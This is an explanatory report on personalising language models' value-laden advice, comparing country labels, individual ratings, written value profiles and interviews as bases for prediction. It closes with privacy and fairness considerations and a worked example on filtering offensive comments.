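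Naming a country in a prompt can change the values in a model's advice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Other models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). When an English prompt named one of nine countries outside the United States, all three models gave advice that was 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations less individualist than when it named no country. These estimates are uncertain because each model gave only ten answers to prompts without a country.

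When the prompt already stated the country, writing it in that country's language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with national averages from the World Values Survey. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the averages overall and 1.85 points more in Nigeria, but 0.43 points less in Japan. Jeripity Venkata attributed the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes. But these comparisons are weak evidence of bias, because the survey questions differed from the dilemmas. For instance, the benchmark for advice on arranged marriage was people's attitudes to divorce. Even after rescaling, a survey average of 4 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as an advice score of 4.

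Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't show that advice should match the national average. A Nigerian user who asks about an arranged marriage may disagree with most Nigerians, and inferring the user's view from the national average would be the ecological fallacy.

### Where naming a country helps

Naming a country works best when its people's views are far from the model's usual answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* measured the distance between a model's answer and the distribution of answers in a country, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compared three ways of naming the country. For GPT-5.4, the distance fell by these amounts from a starting point of about 0.34:

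| Prompt | Fall in distance |
|---|---|
| The user says where they are from | 0.007 |
| The model answers as if it were from the country | 0.031 |
| The model predicts how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 |

Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was no better than role-play. The gains were largest for Jordan in three of the four models. They were also large for Egypt, India and China, but small for Britain, Canada and the United States. In those last three countries, prediction reduced the distance by only 0.010 to 0.025 with GPT-5.4 and increased it with Qwen.

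The paper suggests that models capture the broad contrasts between countries but not the finer ones. All four models improved most on questions about religion and did worse on questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

No prompt could reduce the distance to zero, because each model gave a single answer while people in the same country disagree. On a yes-or-no question that splits a country evenly, either answer is 0.5 away from the real distribution.

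### A person's own judgements and values

The most direct alternative to a group label is a sample of the person's earlier judgements. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares such samples with demographics and with short written descriptions of a person's values, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A language model writes each description by inferring the person's values from some of their ratings. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, uses the description to predict the person's remaining ratings.

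Earlier ratings were the most informative, and the descriptions preserved more than 70% of the ratings' useful information in all four large datasets. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than the descriptions. Using demographics and descriptions together usually worked best.

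Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by their values instead of their demographics. On the safety of chatbot conversations, two such groups preserved 60% of the useful information, and in a version with four groups, each had almost the same demographic mix. On political opinions, the method largely separated liberals from conservatives without using political labels, so it can find a familiar group when that group matters.

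This is only indirect evidence about moral disagreement between people. One of the large datasets does contain moral judgements, but its "raters" are abstract values, rights and duties, each treated as a separate person.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) studied real annotators who labelled the moral concerns expressed in 35,108 tweets. A model with no information about who was labelling reached an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. Adding each annotator's general tendency to use a label raised the score to 66.8. Letting the model also learn how each annotator responded to different texts raised it to 72.8, so individual reactions to particular texts mattered as well as general habits. But the study had only 23 annotators, who provided about 5,600 labels each, and the method can't make predictions for someone who hasn't labelled anything.

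### Interviews and surveys

Interviews can help with a much wider range of questions. Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey. The survey answers it received did not include the one it was predicting.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
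|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from demographics was only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and people's own consistency. The spread of predicted answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human standard deviation, and the correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

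More information doesn't always help. In games with real money, the interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions of people's choices. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models of real individuals across many studies and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the models' answers and the individuals' own. The gains probably depend on how closely the information relates to the question.

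The details given to a model also have to come from the person being simulated. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) let language models add invented details to profiles based on census data. The more details the models added, the further the simulated votes in American presidential elections were from the real results. With the most detailed profiles, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election.

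### Cost and privacy

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. A shorter interview might be enough for many purposes. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about three quarters of the gain over demographics remained.

The interviews covered private matters, including experiences of arrest. The researchers haven't released the interviews, and participants consented only to academic use. A company that wanted similar data about its users would need to protect it just as carefully.

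Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may want to keep their inferred values private, and that the model may infer the wrong ones. But users can read and correct a written description of their values. The researchers also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by characteristics they didn't choose, such as where they were born.

Group labels are easier to collect than individual ratings, but religion, ethnicity and politics are private too, and asking about them is hard to justify if the answers barely improve predictions. A few of a person's ratings of relevant texts will often give better predictions while revealing less about them.

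### The case for group labels

Developers need group labels to find out whether a system serves some people worse than others. Park and colleagues compared accuracy for the political groups that their simulations predicted best and worst. The gap was 7.9 percentage points with demographic profiles and 5.2 with interviews and surveys, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. For groups defined by religious attendance, however, using interviews and surveys widened the gap from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Researchers can make these comparisons without showing the labels to the model.

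Group labels also help in choosing raters. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of ten people has a 35% chance of including none of its members. Such a panel could fail to flag a text that offends most of that group. Recruiting raters from each group avoids this without assuming that members of a group agree.

The average or majority view of a group is more relevant when a community needs a single rule than when a system serves individuals. A religious forum, for example, has to decide which posts to allow for everyone, even if many members disagree. Asking the members would still be better than having a model guess their views.

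If developers know only a person's group, conditioning on it is a reasonable starting point. Where survey data exist, they should use the actual survey figures. For the World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues built a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. It predicted about 39% of individual answers correctly, compared with 17% to 28% for the language models. On the American questions, the best model only matched the table.

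Demographic labels can improve trained models too, at least where groups clearly differ. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with parts that can specialise in different demographic groups. The model had the lowest error for every group in a dataset of toxicity ratings by 17,172 people, but it did worse than a standard language model on chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence. It also learned the habits of individual annotators, some of whom appeared in both the training and test data, so demographics may not explain all of the improvement.

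A small average share of disagreement between groups can hide large differences on a few items, such as the difference between political parties on abortion. That is a reason to use group labels for those items, after measuring the differences with enough raters from each group, but not to add a label to every prompt, which could distort the model's answers to other questions.

### A worked choice: filtering offensive comments

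Suppose a website wants to hide comments that a particular user would find offensive. The site knows each user's country, and it could also ask new users to rate a few comments.

In the D3CODE ratings, country and region accounted for 3.6% of all the variance, and differences in strictness between people in the same country for 39.5%. If the site combines a user's ratings with what it already knows in the best way, the remaining uncertainty about that user's strictness is

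**remaining variance = v × e / (n × v + e)**

Here *n* is the number of comments the user has rated, and *e* is the variance of a single rating around the user's general level. The variance in strictness, *v*, is 43.1 if the site ignores country and 39.5 if it uses country. Setting *e* to the remaining 56.9 is cautious, because that figure includes differences between comments, which the site could partly predict.

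| Comments rated by the user | Remaining variance without country | Remaining variance with country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.1 | 39.5 |
| 1 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A single rating reduces uncertainty about a user's strictness far more than knowing their country does, and after ten ratings the country adds almost nothing. The site should therefore ask new users to rate about ten varied comments, and it should leave country out of the estimate. For users who skip this step, it can start from the average strictness measured in their country.

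The 3.6% doesn't cover comments that offend people in some countries much more than in others. To find them, the site should recruit raters from many countries. It should use national averages only for comments whose ratings clearly differ by country. It should also compare the filter's error rates by country, without giving the model the country label.
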